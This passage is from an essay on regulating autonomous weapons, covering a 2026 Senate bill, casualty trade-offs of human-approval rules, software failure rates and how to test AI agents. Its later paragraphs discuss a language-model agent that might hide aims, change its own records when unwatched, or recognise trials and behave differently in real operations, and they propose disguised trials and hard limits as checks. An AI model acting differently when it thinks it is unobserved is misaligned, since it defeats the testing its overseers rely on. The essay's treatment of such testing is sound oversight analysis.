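Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June 2026 whose requirements don't depend on whether a weapon has goals. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require ways to stop an attack, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and new tests after any significant software update. An independent team would also have to try to jam and deceive weapons that can attack without supervision. The Pentagon would have to record cases in which a system chose a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired.

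The bill's weakness is that it requires supervision and a means of stopping an attack only "when appropriate given system design". The maker of a drone without an antenna could argue that the design leaves no place for a shut-off, even though the missing antenna is the problem.

Tests for hidden aims, by contrast, are hard to justify unless a system might have such aims. Testers might give a planning agent a chance to change its own records when nobody appears to be watching, then compare its behaviour with what it does under open supervision. Running this test on a heat-seeking missile would waste money that could pay for trials with decoy flares. The test makes more sense for a language-model agent that can recognise a test, plan several steps ahead and change files. Even someone with a low estimate of its agency might want the test, in case training has taught it to hide cheating.

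### What strictness costs

Pentagon leaders have long disagreed about the drawbacks of restraint. Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, then in charge of buying weapons, who warned in 2016 that other countries would be less constrained and that the United States would be at a "fundamental disadvantage" if it didn't follow. A year later General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he favoured keeping people involved in the decision to kill.

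Defence against drones is probably the best current case for moving faster. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the counter-drone task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Vincent (2026) also reports, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth reissued guidance in November intended to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

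Suppose a gun protects an air base. If an officer has to approve each shot, one extra drone gets through in every 100 attacks and kills five people, which makes 50 deaths per 1,000 attacks. If the gun fires automatically, it hits a friendly helicopter once in 10,000 attacks and kills four people, which makes 0.4 deaths per 1,000 attacks. Requiring approval for each shot would be a bad rule for this gun. Kelly's bill partly allows for such cases, since it would not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

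The answer could change at a base beside a busy civilian airport. If the gun hit an airliner carrying 200 people once in 2,000 attacks, automatic fire would kill 100 people per 1,000 attacks, twice as many as would die if the gun waited for approval. An army could reasonably set different rules for each base, even though the gun and its software are the same.

Delay in buying a weapon does separate harm from delay in deciding to fire it. If a gun would save two lives a month, a three-month trial means six more deaths. The trial is still worthwhile if it has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, because it then saves ten lives on average. Cutting a month of paperwork that finds no faults would save two lives. Kendall's worry about falling behind is harder to put into numbers, since the result might be a lost battle. But it applies much more to rules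 that slow a weapon in combat than to keeping a log.

### When nobody knows the failure rate

All these calculations use invented failure rates, and real ones are hard to obtain. Scharre reports that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code in some projects. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless. Testing can also miss failures that occur under predictable conditions. When F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem testing hadn't revealed.

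An army can make some progress without knowing the drone's exact failure rate. In the example, the small missile load saves 108 lives per failure but leads to 50 more deaths per 1,000 missions, so it is worthwhile if the drone fails more often than about once in 2,200 missions. The army only has to find out whether the drone fails more or less often than that, and about 6,500 failure-free trials would be enough to show that it fails less often. Until then, keeping the limit is the safer choice, provided that it causes as few extra deaths as the army thinks.

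Critics can also object that agency is itself evidence about failure. A missile seeker and a language-model agent might each complete 3,000 trials without a serious error. The seeker cannot tell a trial from a battle, so its record is good evidence about battles that resemble the trials. If the agent can recognise a trial, it may behave differently in a real operation. Its failure rate in war could then differ from its failure rate in trials, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

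This objection is right about how testers should read a clean record. But they need to know whether the system can recognise a test and whether it then behaves differently. They can investigate both, for example by disguising some trials as routine work, without deciding whether the system acts for reasons of its own. A sufficiently capable model might still recognise these trials as tests, as the researcher quoted by Mills feared. Its commander would then have to rely on limits that hold however it behaves, such as giving it no direct connection to weapons and having analysts check each target against evidence it can't alter.
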